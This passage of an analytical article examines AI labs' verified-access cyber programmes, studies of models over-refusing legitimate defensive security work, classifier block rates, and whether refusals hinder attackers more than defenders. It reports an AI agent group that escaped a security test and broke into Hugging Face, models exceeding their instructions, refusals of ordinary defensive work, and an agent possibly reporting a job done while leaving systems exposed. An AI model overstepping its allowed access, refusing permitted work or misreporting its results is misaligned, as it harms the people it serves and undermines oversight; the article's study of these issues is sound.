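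OpenAI's rules have a similar gap between what the access is for and where the firm may use it. OpenAI lists authorised penetration testing among Red's main uses and allows work on systems that the customer has explicit permission to test. But its onboarding instructions exclude "externally offered security services" from internal use, which seems to rule out an ordinary paid test. Approved partners can use the models in managed services and customer engagements through a separate route, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program.

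To get Red, the firm must go through a business check by Persona, an identity-verification company, and then OpenAI's own suitability review. It must also use single sign-on, which lets employees reach several services through one company login. For GPT-6 Cyber through the API, OpenAI by default accepts requests only from network addresses the firm has registered.

The extra step for client work is sensible because a testing firm could otherwise resell access to people who would have failed the check themselves. But the programmes suit in-house teams better than the outside specialists hired by smaller companies that have no team of their own. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, so a start-up that wants to sell one must wait.

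### Identity documents and confidential flaws

The engineer Herman Õunapuu objected to showing a passport before he could test his own service. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets individuals skip this identity check. OpenAI says the check helps it judge requests for access responsibly. Anthropic accepts links to public evidence of an applicant's work, but only in addition to an identity document.

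Identity checks are less work for people with an employer, because one representative completes Anthropic's check for the organisation and an administrator can then add colleagues. Independent researchers also take a greater risk, particularly if they publish under a pseudonym, because the lab will hold their real name alongside a record of the systems they investigated.

That record is a problem even for people who don't mind showing a passport, because a conversation about an unreported flaw can contain everything needed to exploit it. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, and by default people must also be able to review what the programme's automated systems flag. Organisations exempt from retention can avoid this for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. Individuals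 don't have either option yet.

The labs have good reason to keep these records because users with weaker filters need closer monitoring. The objection is to what else a lab might do with the data, and OpenAI gave its users cause to worry about that in October.

OpenAI emailed people who had Blue on personal accounts that from 29 November it would use their sessions "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse". The change would apply even to users who had switched training off. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* that the account security OpenAI requires for Blue switches training off automatically. Business and enterprise customers were exempt from the change.

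Some researchers feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models that competed with them. According to Johnson, Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, replied that users could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse, but the email's wording was broader. A researcher deciding whether to show the model an unreported flaw would want the terms to include the narrower promise, because a company can change its plans after the flaw is in its records.

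### Delay and exclusion

Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is short enough for planned work but less useful to somebody who discovers during an attack that they need access. Red Team Access takes at least several times as long, and customers who get Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. OpenAI tells applicants that the identity check may be quick but that the final timing depends on a broader review. Organisations that know they will need access can avoid much of the delay by applying early.

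The published figures don't show how well the programmes cope with demand. Anthropic gives targets for reviews, and the labs have given approximate numbers of partners for Glasswing and Fairwind. But neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme documentation gives the number of applicants, the approval rate or actual review times. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a typical firm in Anthropic's Red Team queue waits three weeks or three months, or whether small firms are rejected more often than large ones.

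An applicant who fails has limited ways to object. Anthropic allows another application after seven days. OpenAI may offer another attempt at verification, but its support staff can't overturn the result or explain the checks behind it. Applicants in regions where Daybreak isn't available can't qualify, however good their evidence is. OpenAI also admits that it removed some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and invited those users to reapply, but didn't guarantee that they would get their access back.

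The labs that decide who passes an identity check also influence which security companies succeed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. If one security company has a model that finds flaws its rival's tools miss, the rival may lose customers through no fault of its own. The labs also profit, because they can sell their strongest models while keeping them from the general public.

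Their main reply is to share the benefits with people who don't use the model directly. In August, Anthropic began working with security companies to build Mythos into products that return a specific result, such as a suggested patch, and don't let users ask for an exploit. It also let business customers scan their own code with Mythos through a tool called Claude Security, and set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services.

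These schemes should help a hospital that needs its software repaired and has nobody to spend weeks on an application. They do much less for a two-person testing business, which needs control of the model to investigate a system properly. They also strengthen the security companies that already have access, because small customers must now pay those companies to get the benefits of Mythos.

### Stolen accounts and misuse by approved users

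A verified account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one because it has weaker filters and lets the thief pose as a trusted user. Most of the account rules are meant to prevent this kind of theft. A physical security key won't work on a fake login page, which could capture a password. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their API keys, the codes that let a program use the model, at least every seven days, so that a leaked key soon stops working. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys, even for Defense Access. Seat limits reduce the number of people whose accounts an attacker could steal.

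These rules protect honest users from thieves, but they don't stop an approved user from turning dishonest or an organisation from letting the wrong people in. For example, the US government suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos when only selected organisations had the model. The labs therefore continue to monitor verified users, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This means honest customers also risk losing access, perhaps in the middle of a job.

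Checking the user's identity also doesn't protect against a model that goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in August that reduced safeguards increase this risk as well as the risk of misuse. During a test that summer, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, and no dishonest customer was involved. Johnson reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of that incident to teach it to leave alone the systems its user has placed off limits. OpenAI also advises customers who build their own agents to check each proposed action against the work they have permission to do, and to stop the agent whenever that check is unavailable.

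## How often legitimate security work is blocked

Users without verification work under the default restrictions, and accounts of these differ widely. Customers on forums described blocks on everyday tasks, while Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to an older model. Complaint counts can't establish how often legitimate work is blocked, but researchers can estimate it by giving models a known set of legitimate requests and counting the refusals.

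### A student competition

Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and testing company, did this in *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026). They used 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They chose the competition because it permits all of the students' work, so any refusal affects a legitimate user.

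The test covered three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. Overall, they refused 12.2% of the prompts.

| Comparison | Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| | GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| | Llama 3.3 | 6.6% |
| Task | System hardening | 43.8% |
| | Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| | Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
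| | Incident response | 18.9% |
| | Log analysis | 0% |
| Vocabulary | With an attack term, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| | Without one | 11.2% |
| Authorisation | With a sign of it, such as "I'm on the blue team" | 21.8% |
| | Without one | 11.6% |

The figure for system hardening is the most surprising, because hardening, which means making a system's settings more secure, is among the most defensive kinds of security work. Campbell and colleagues note that someone under attack has little time to reword a refused request. An automated agent may not be able to reword it at all, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

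Students who explained their role got more refusals, which seems perverse. Campbell and colleagues suggest that an explanation may lead the model to treat the request as sensitive, or that it may resemble a jailbreak, since attackers often claim to be security researchers.

### How far to trust the percentages

Campbell and colleagues counted refusals with a program that searched for typical refusal phrases, some of which could also appear in a helpful answer. For example, it counted any response containing "potentially dangerous" as a refusal, though a model might write that as a warning before giving full instructions. It also combined outright refusals, polite deflections and vague advice into one total.

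Three of the researchers checked 200 responses by hand. The program had flagged 50% of them as refusals, but the researchers agreed on only 35%. They conclude that their published rates are upper bounds.

That conclusion may be too cautious. The program flagged half of the checked responses as refusals but only 12.2% of the full set, so the checked sample almost certainly contained far more refusals than a random sample would. The program and the researchers agreed on 80% of the 200 checked responses, which implies that about 35 of the 100 it flagged were not refusals and that it missed about five refusals among the other 100. If the same error rates apply to the full set, the two kinds of mistake roughly cancel out and the true rate is still about 12%. But this estimate depends heavily on the number of missed refusals, and a rate anywhere from about 9% to 18% is plausible.

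Models refused prompts containing attack terms 2.72 times as often as prompts without them, and Campbell and colleagues call these terms the dominant predictor of refusal. But predictions based only on attack terms and signs of authorisation scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827.

These results are consistent because the terms were rare. Based on the published percentages, only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained any of the 11 terms on the team's list, and those prompts account for about 37 of the 291 refusals. The other 250 or so refusals came from prompts with none of the terms, so a student who avoided the word "exploit" would have escaped few refusals. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models react to how close a request's meaning is to something harmful, which is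 harder for a defender to avoid than particular words.

Most of the comparisons are also between different prompts, so some of the gap could come from the tasks themselves. A student who writes "exploit" is often asking for something riskier than a student who doesn't, and people may be most likely to mention their authorisation when they know a request looks bad.

To separate the two, the team removed the signs of authorisation from prompts without changing the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but the team describes rewriting prompts that the models had refused. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some of those prompts might have succeeded the second time without any change, and the paper doesn't report retrying them unchanged. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both an attack term and a sign of authorisation,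 seems to be based on only about ten prompts.

Some refusals in the study would be correct by a lab's own standards. To train competitors, one student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network every five seconds. Llama refused but complied with a reworded version. Anthropic's July list for Fable 5 puts this kind of password attack in the high-risk category, so a block under that list would be deliberate. The study measures how often models refuse legitimate users, which is what the complaints are about, but it can't show how often models break their own rules.

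The paper also doesn't show how the refusals affected the student teams' performance. The researchers planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, but the paper gives no result.

The age of the models is a more serious limitation, since all three date from 2024. The study also measured refusals in the models' own answers, whereas many of the blocks customers complained about in 2026 came from separate classifiers. The study is good evidence that safety-trained models can refuse ordinary defensive work, but its percentages can't be applied to Fable or GPT-6.

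### Tests on newer models

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models and found much higher refusal rates on some harmless tasks. The researchers built simple dummy websites with obvious flaws, made them appear under the addresses of real organisations in areas such as government and healthcare, and asked eight models to exploit the sites.

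GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85%, Gemini 3 Flash 70% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13%. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 refused on the grounds that the address belonged to a real website, although checking the server could have shown that it was a dummy.

The researchers then planted the same flaws in pages that blended into real websites. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of these tasks, while GPT-5.2 had the highest rate, at 62%. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 never refused, although Sonnet 4.5 had refused all the harmless tasks. Jones and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the models judging a target by its address. In their example, Claude Code declined to attack Wikipedia's address but agreed to attack "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, even though a user can point that name to somebody else's server.

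With models like these, the developer worried about her login page might get help if she tests a copy on her own laptop but be refused if she gives the product's public address, even though the code and the flaw are the same.

The 100% rates show how these models go wrong, but not how often users encounter the problem, because few testers disguise a practice website as a hospital's. A more ordinary test found almost no obstacle. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), researchers ran 400 attacks on one deliberately vulnerable system and told the models that this was authorised penetration testing. If a model refused at the start, their program repeated the authorisation once, which overcame every such refusal.

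This seems to contradict the competition study, where requests with signs of authorisation were refused more often. The instructions may explain the difference. Those in the 400 runs described a whole professional assignment, while a student might add only a few words about a team or a contest. The 400 runs also used different models (a Claude Sonnet model, Gemini Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and a small open-weight Qwen model), none in Fable's class. The two studies suggest that claiming authorisation can help or hurt depending on the model and the wording, which fits users' complaint that responses are inconsistent.

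### Fable 5 in independent tests

None of those experiments included Fable 5, whose classifiers prompted many of the complaints. The best outside evidence on them comes from companies that were trying to measure something else, namely how capable the model was. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, DeepLearning.AI's article about the June launch, collected their results:

- **Artificial Analysis:** Opus 4.8 replaced Fable on about 8% of the tasks in a broad set of ten tests.
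- **Agents' Last Exam:** Fable declined about 35% of a set of long tasks.
- **Vals AI:** Fable refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Many of these blocks were unrelated to security. Most of the fallbacks Artificial Analysis recorded were on science questions, and the safeguards also flagged science questions on Agents' Last Exam. Test questions are also harder and more technical than most people's daily requests. But the Vals AI result supports the complainants, because it suggests that a customer who used Fable mainly for security in June could expect a block on almost every request. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the refusals also affected Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests the kind of command-line work ordinary programmers do all day.

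The Vals AI scores also show how an average can hide a concentrated problem. When the company counted every refusal as a wrong answer, Fable's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Fable returned in July with an extra classifier, and Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives some idea of how much less useful this made it to programmers. Mercor, which tests models on professional work, had tested Fable in June and ran the same tests again after its return. Fable's software engineering score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, which cut its lead over Opus 4.8 roughly in half.

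Almost all of that loss came from tasks that involved diagnosing faults from the records a running system produces, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score fell by two points on tasks that involved connecting pieces of software and hardly changed on professional-services work. Mercor does not report how many tasks went to Opus 4.8, so something other than the classifier may explain part of the drop. Still, the pattern matches Anthropic's warning that the new classifier would flag more harmless debugging.

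### Why both sides can be right

The overall block rate can be low even when the rate for security workers is very high, because most people use AI models for other things. If 40 out of 1,000 sessions involve security work, and the classifiers block all 40 and nothing else, the overall rate is 4% while the rate for security work is 100%. Anthropic could then truthfully report that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, even though the model was useless to every security professional.

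The same 4% could also describe a much milder problem:

| Security sessions blocked | Other sessions blocked | Overall rate | Rate for security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 40 | 0 of 960 | 4% | 100% |
| 20 of 40 | 20 of 960 | 4% | 50% |
| 4 of 40 | 36 of 960 | 4% | 10% |

The milder cases are realistic because Anthropic's published total also covers biology, which may account for many of the fallbacks. Without separate totals, nobody outside the company can tell which row is most accurate.

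Heloir Yan argues in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that 5% is comfortable for a chat but means something different for an agent that works for eight hours. A chat may contain only a few requests, whereas an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, any of which could trigger the classifier.

If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of triggering a mistaken block, a five-step conversation has about a 0.5% chance of at least one, and a 500-step job has about a 39% chance. Real steps are not independent, since a job that never touches security may run for days without trouble, but long jobs do give the classifier more opportunities to make a mistake. An average across all sessions, most of which may be short, would understate the risk for long jobs.

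Counting by session can also overstate the problem. A session in which one request out of 200 falls back to Opus 4.8 counts the same as one in which Fable answers nothing. The interruption may hardly matter to a user who still gets a good answer.

### What the labs measure

The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, in a test of several models across seven languages and 16 policy areas. Anthropic tested the models on single questions, with no coding project or long task attached, and without the classifiers that accompany them in normal use. The result suggests that Fable's own training causes very few mistaken refusals, which would leave the classifiers responsible for most of the blocks its users see.

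Anthropic also publishes a more direct measure of how often its safeguards block defensive work. For the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card, it sampled cyber-related sessions with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how much of this work different models' safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The results appear in charts, so the comparison between models is clearer than the exact rates.

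In a separate test of requests to find vulnerabilities, Anthropic again sampled real traffic and distinguished searches of source code from searches of compiled programs. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer source-code searches than Fable 5, as the rule change intended. It also blocked slightly fewer than Opus 5, though Anthropic says that difference is probably noise.

Real traffic is a better basis for estimating block rates than exam questions, and the improvement since June is probably genuine. But the sample of defensive work leaves out some of the people with the strongest complaints. If the developer asks Claude to fix her login page and then write a script to test it, the session might not count as purely defensive, despite her defensive purpose. A penetration tester's authorised attack would not count either. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already had safeguards, so the sample also missed customers who had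 stopped using Claude for security work.

These results are harder to interpret because the meaning of "false positive" is unclear. In July, Anthropic used the term for blocks inside the safety margin. The September card defines it as a block on a use the classifier is not intended to block, but also says the classifiers will deliberately block some benign uses. It is unclear whether those deliberate blocks count as false positives. This matters because Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 even though it chose a wider safety margin.

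Other published figures are relative. Anthropic expected 85% fewer interventions with Opus 5, and Pogorelec reports 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests of Fable 5.2. An 85% reduction could take a customer's intervention rate from 20% to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. The first change could make an unusable model usable, but many customers would not notice the second.

OpenAI's test of the monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex measured how often the monitor's flags were correct, and its Daybreak test measured how many advanced requests each model completed. Neither test used a representative sample of customers' security work.

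| Denominator | What the labs have published |
|---|---|
| All Fable 5 sessions | Fewer than 5% fell back at launch, for any reason |
| Harmless questions on sensitive subjects, without classifiers | Fable 5 refused 0.01% |
| Purely defensive sessions sampled from Opus models | Block rates for several Claude models, in charts |
| Difficult prompts flagged by OpenAI's monitor | 37.1% belonged in the risky categories |
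| Advanced security requests in OpenAI's Daybreak test | GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access |
| All security sessions in normal use | No block rate |
| Authorised penetration tests in normal use | No block rate |
| Customers who do security work | No count of how many meet blocks, or how often |

The missing figures would be hard to produce exactly, because a lab can't tell from a conversation whether a penetration test is authorised. But both companies now have verified users whose work they have checked. They could run the default safeguards on a sample of those users' sessions, without blocking anything, and publish the share that the safeguards would have blocked. Verified users are the defenders whose legitimacy is easiest to establish, though they are not typical of all defenders.

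Companies can already measure the rate for their own staff. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* recommends recording how often Fable falls back, to learn which tasks trigger the classifiers and build a case for trusted access. It also advises sending explicit security work straight to Opus 4.8, so a switch doesn't interrupt it. If many customers do this, Fable's overall fallback rate will fall even if its classifiers don't improve, because the sessions most likely to trigger them will be on another model.

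## Whether refusals hinder attackers more than defenders

Users might accept many mistaken refusals if refusals also kept attackers from doing serious damage. Critics say they mostly don't, because attackers use models without restrictions. The labs reply that their strongest models can do things unrestricted ones can't yet, and that withholding those abilities for even a few months gives defenders time to prepare.

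If the critics are right, we would expect most attackers to use models that rarely refuse, and their attacks to succeed anyway. The labs' view implies that attackers will keep trying to get the restricted models, and that defenders with early access are fixing flaws nobody else can find yet. The critics could be right about some tasks and the labs about others.

Most of the unrestricted models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. The developer can't monitor a downloaded copy or ban its user, and the user can often undo the training that makes the model refuse.

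### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented case of refusals hindering a defender is from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. It entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a first-hand account of the investigation.

The security team had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. The team wanted AI models to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

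The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers, which kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside Hugging Face. The team used AI to finish the analysis in hours and says this work would usually take days. It does not say how long the refusals delayed it.

The first account did not name the models that refused, but a later report from Hugging Face identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). The safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one, according to noze's summary of the report, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The newsletter tl;dr sec pointed out that the report mentions no refusals by OpenAI's models, so the case is evidence about only one lab's safeguards.

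Anthropic classes incident response and malware analysis as benign in its July list, so many of these blocks were probably false positives. A more accurate classifier could have allowed the work without a policy change. Fable had returned two weeks earlier with the extra classifier that flags harmless debugging more often, though the timing does not prove that this classifier caused the blocks.

Critics of the restrictions quickly took up the case. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders need the same capabilities. David Sacks wrote that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security", a month after defending the suspension of Fable over a gap in those guardrails. In its more moderate disclosure,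 Hugging Face called the experience "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a security test. Antipov reports that OpenAI had switched off its production classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. The case therefore doesn't show which models criminals choose. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. However, OpenAI was judging its own product after the event, and guardrails that detect an attack may not stop it. If OpenAI is right, the incident supports both sides, because safeguards might have caught the attack but did slow the investigation.

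### OpenCode and the Talos post

OpenCode, which makes an open-source AI agent for programmers, announced on 17 October 2026 that attackers had broken into an older system overnight. The breach affected 1.4% of the users of OpenCode Console, its online platform. Some of them stored their API keys for AI models there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) quotes the company's statement, which linked the breach to "a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Skeptics replied that nobody had shown the thieves were using the keys for distillation.

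*Хакери зламали інструмент для кодування штучного інтелекту OpenCode* (roughly, "Hackers broke into the AI coding tool OpenCode"; Сизов, 2026) presents the response to the breach as a sign that companies without verified access struggle to defend themselves against large AI-driven attacks. But the article does not quote a refused request, name a model that refused or estimate the time lost. In the ordinary clean-up it describes, Anthropic and Google disabled the keys they thought were exposed, OpenAI worked with OpenCode to restore access and refund customers, and OpenCode told affected users to replace their keys.

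The breach is better evidence about attackers than about refusals. Developers reported unauthorised charges of hundreds of dollars, and in some cases more than $1,000, so somebody was using stolen keys to run American models. Since unrestricted models can be downloaded, whoever used the keys probably wanted more than a model without restrictions.

The August post from Cisco's Talos group bases its argument on the Hugging Face case and adds no separate incident. In *The safety penalty* (2026), the security researcher David Bianco writes that the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response, but he doesn't say by how much. His more useful point is that Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because its business is hosting open-weight models. A hospital's security team that met the same refusal would probably have had to read the log by hand.

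Bianco argues that restrictions were worth accepting while the leading models were far ahead, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. He wants defenders to have the final say over what their AI may do, which he calls operational sovereignty. According to Antipov's summary, an organisation could run a model on its own hardware, rent cloud capacity for one, or automatically send refused requests to a backup it controls. Groups of organisations in one industry could also pay for a shared model. Bianco suggests first measuring how often the current model refuses.

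His remedy would have worked for Hugging Face, but a defender who needs abilities that only the restricted models have still depends on verified access.

### What attackers use

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. In a post quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), it attributed the lower cost of such attacks largely to freely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A hacking framework is software that directs a model through the steps of an attack. The NCSC said the framework getting the most attention was Artex.

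Artex has no model of its own, so each attacker chooses one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Claude and GPT among the models that attackers can connect. On the attacker-controlled copies that investigators analysed, however, Chinese models were the most common. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated, which the FBI attributes to their balance of capabilities, low cost, and lack of visible guardrails when the user describes the work as penetration testing.

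These attackers did serious damage without the best models. The FBI links Artex to the theft of personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Another attack gave the attackers a route to more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service. In some intrusions, they gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that officials have also tied the tool to breaches at both agencies.

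Withdrawing Artex did little to stop it spreading. The developer took the tool off GitHub on 8 October, but ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427 exposed control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after that date. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

This is good evidence for the critics, but it does not show that refusals have no effect. Attackers may be using DeepSeek, a weaker tool, partly because Claude and GPT refused their requests. Whether that matters depends on how difficult the attack is. A weaker model is good enough for attacks like those the NCSC has seen. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting, and said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks.

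Some attackers have preferred the restricted models, though. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 used Claude, even though Anthropic could watch the traffic and ban the accounts. According to AgentLair (2026), Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including writing exploit code, collecting credentials and sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at only four to six points in each campaign, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Open-weight models were further behind then, so the attackers had more to gain by taking the risk. Bianco writes that after the labs banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models they ran themselves.

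Illegal resellers also show that attackers still want hosted models, perhaps because the models are more capable or because somebody else's account is cheap and anonymous. A resold account normally has the same safeguards as any other, so refusals can still stop an attacker who buys one. This is one of the few cases where a refusal by an American lab directly affects the people the NCSC describes.

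In the labs' illustrative calculation, the value of a block depended on whether the attacker could get the same help elsewhere. For a routine attack on a badly maintained server, almost every blocked attacker probably could, so the labs' claim has to rest on harder tasks.

### How far open-weight models trail

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* on 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the strongest closed models had six to seven months earlier.

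Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in the summer that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as taking programs apart or exploiting websites, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and nobody was defending the network.

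The two estimates don't show that the gap widened between summer and autumn, because the organisations used different tests and models. AISI also warned that it could not predict from its result whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

In the US, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. Its full assessment found the model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models (CAISI names Opus 4.8 among the public models ahead of it). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it level with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. These results are compatible if the companies' tests were too easy to separate the best models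 from good ones. Many real security jobs may be that easy too.

The open-weight models' own safeguards did little to hinder the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

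Price differences make the gap matter less for common attacks. At advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek got less far, but an attacker looking for any vulnerable company could use it to try about 70 targets for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

### What the head start buys

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind, one as capable would have been due in October or November. The abilities that first appeared in Mythos 5.2 in November would follow in May or June 2027. The lag is an average over a wide range of tasks, so particular abilities may spread much sooner or later.

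Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Some would have let an attacker who had already taken over the part of the browser that displays web pages break out into the more privileged main program. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) calls such flaws notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing, the usual method of feeding a program large amounts of unexpected input. An attacker who gets a similar model six months later will have fewer flaws left to find.

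But attackers can also use a fix to find the original flaw. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to build exploits from published patches, and the model succeeded with 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. It also produced 8 complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without access to the source code. Each attack gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic found that its public models could also build exploits from patches with their safeguards off, though less often.

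By the end of October, attackers no longer needed an Anthropic model for some of this work. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in Firefox's public code but had not yet shipped them to users, so even people who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for a while.

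Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in a file server in January, and open-weight models could not find it until July. The maker publishes a fix on 1 February. A company that installs it the next day closes the hole five months before attackers could have found it themselves. But attackers can work backwards from the published fix, so a company that waits until 1 April is protected by the open-weight models' lag only in January and is exposed for the next two months.

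Faster discovery could even make things worse for organisations that are slow to patch, since every fix gives attackers another clue. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in early November that the Linux kernel, the core of many servers and phones, had received more than a thousand fixes in one month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. On 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, the NCSC urged organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

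The head start also helps only defenders who have the stronger model or use software repaired with it. A security team that Fable blocks and that lacks verified access may end up using GLM-5.3, as the attackers do. The team benefits from Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, but it can't use the restricted models to repair software its own company wrote.

### Which restrictions the evidence supports

The case for a default block depends on how much the task helps an attacker, and on whether open-weight models can already do it.

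| Task | Value to an attacker | What open-weight models can do | Case for a default block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the logs of an attack | Very low | GLM-5.2 handled Hugging Face's investigation | Very weak |
| Analysing malware | Some, for copying it or avoiding detection | Decode attack code well enough for an investigation | Weak |
| Finding flaws in source code | High if the code is public | Match leading models on some tests | Weak for most flaws |
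| Finding flaws in compiled programs | High | Do simpler work, but trail the best models | Moderate while the lag lasts |
| Building exploits | Highest | Build some from published fixes | Strong for difficult new exploits, weak for simple ones |

Attackers rarely need a log of what they have just done, while defenders may need to read one within hours of an attack. A stolen log can contain credentials, but extracting them takes little skill. Hugging Face's experience is strong evidence against blocking log analysis, and Anthropic's stated policy is already not to block it.

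Malware analysis is harder to separate from risky work because malware usually arrives as a compiled program. A classifier that blocks people from searching binaries for flaws has to distinguish someone examining a virus from someone examining a commercial product. Attackers can learn from other people's malware, but they can already study it with open-weight models that refuse very little.

An owner with the source code can repair a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while an attacker still has to turn the flaw into a working attack. Attackers can read open-source code too, so blocking models from searching it would keep the flaws that are hardest to find from them for longer. But it would also stop thousands of small software teams from finding flaws that anyone could find with GLM. Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws fits this evidence.

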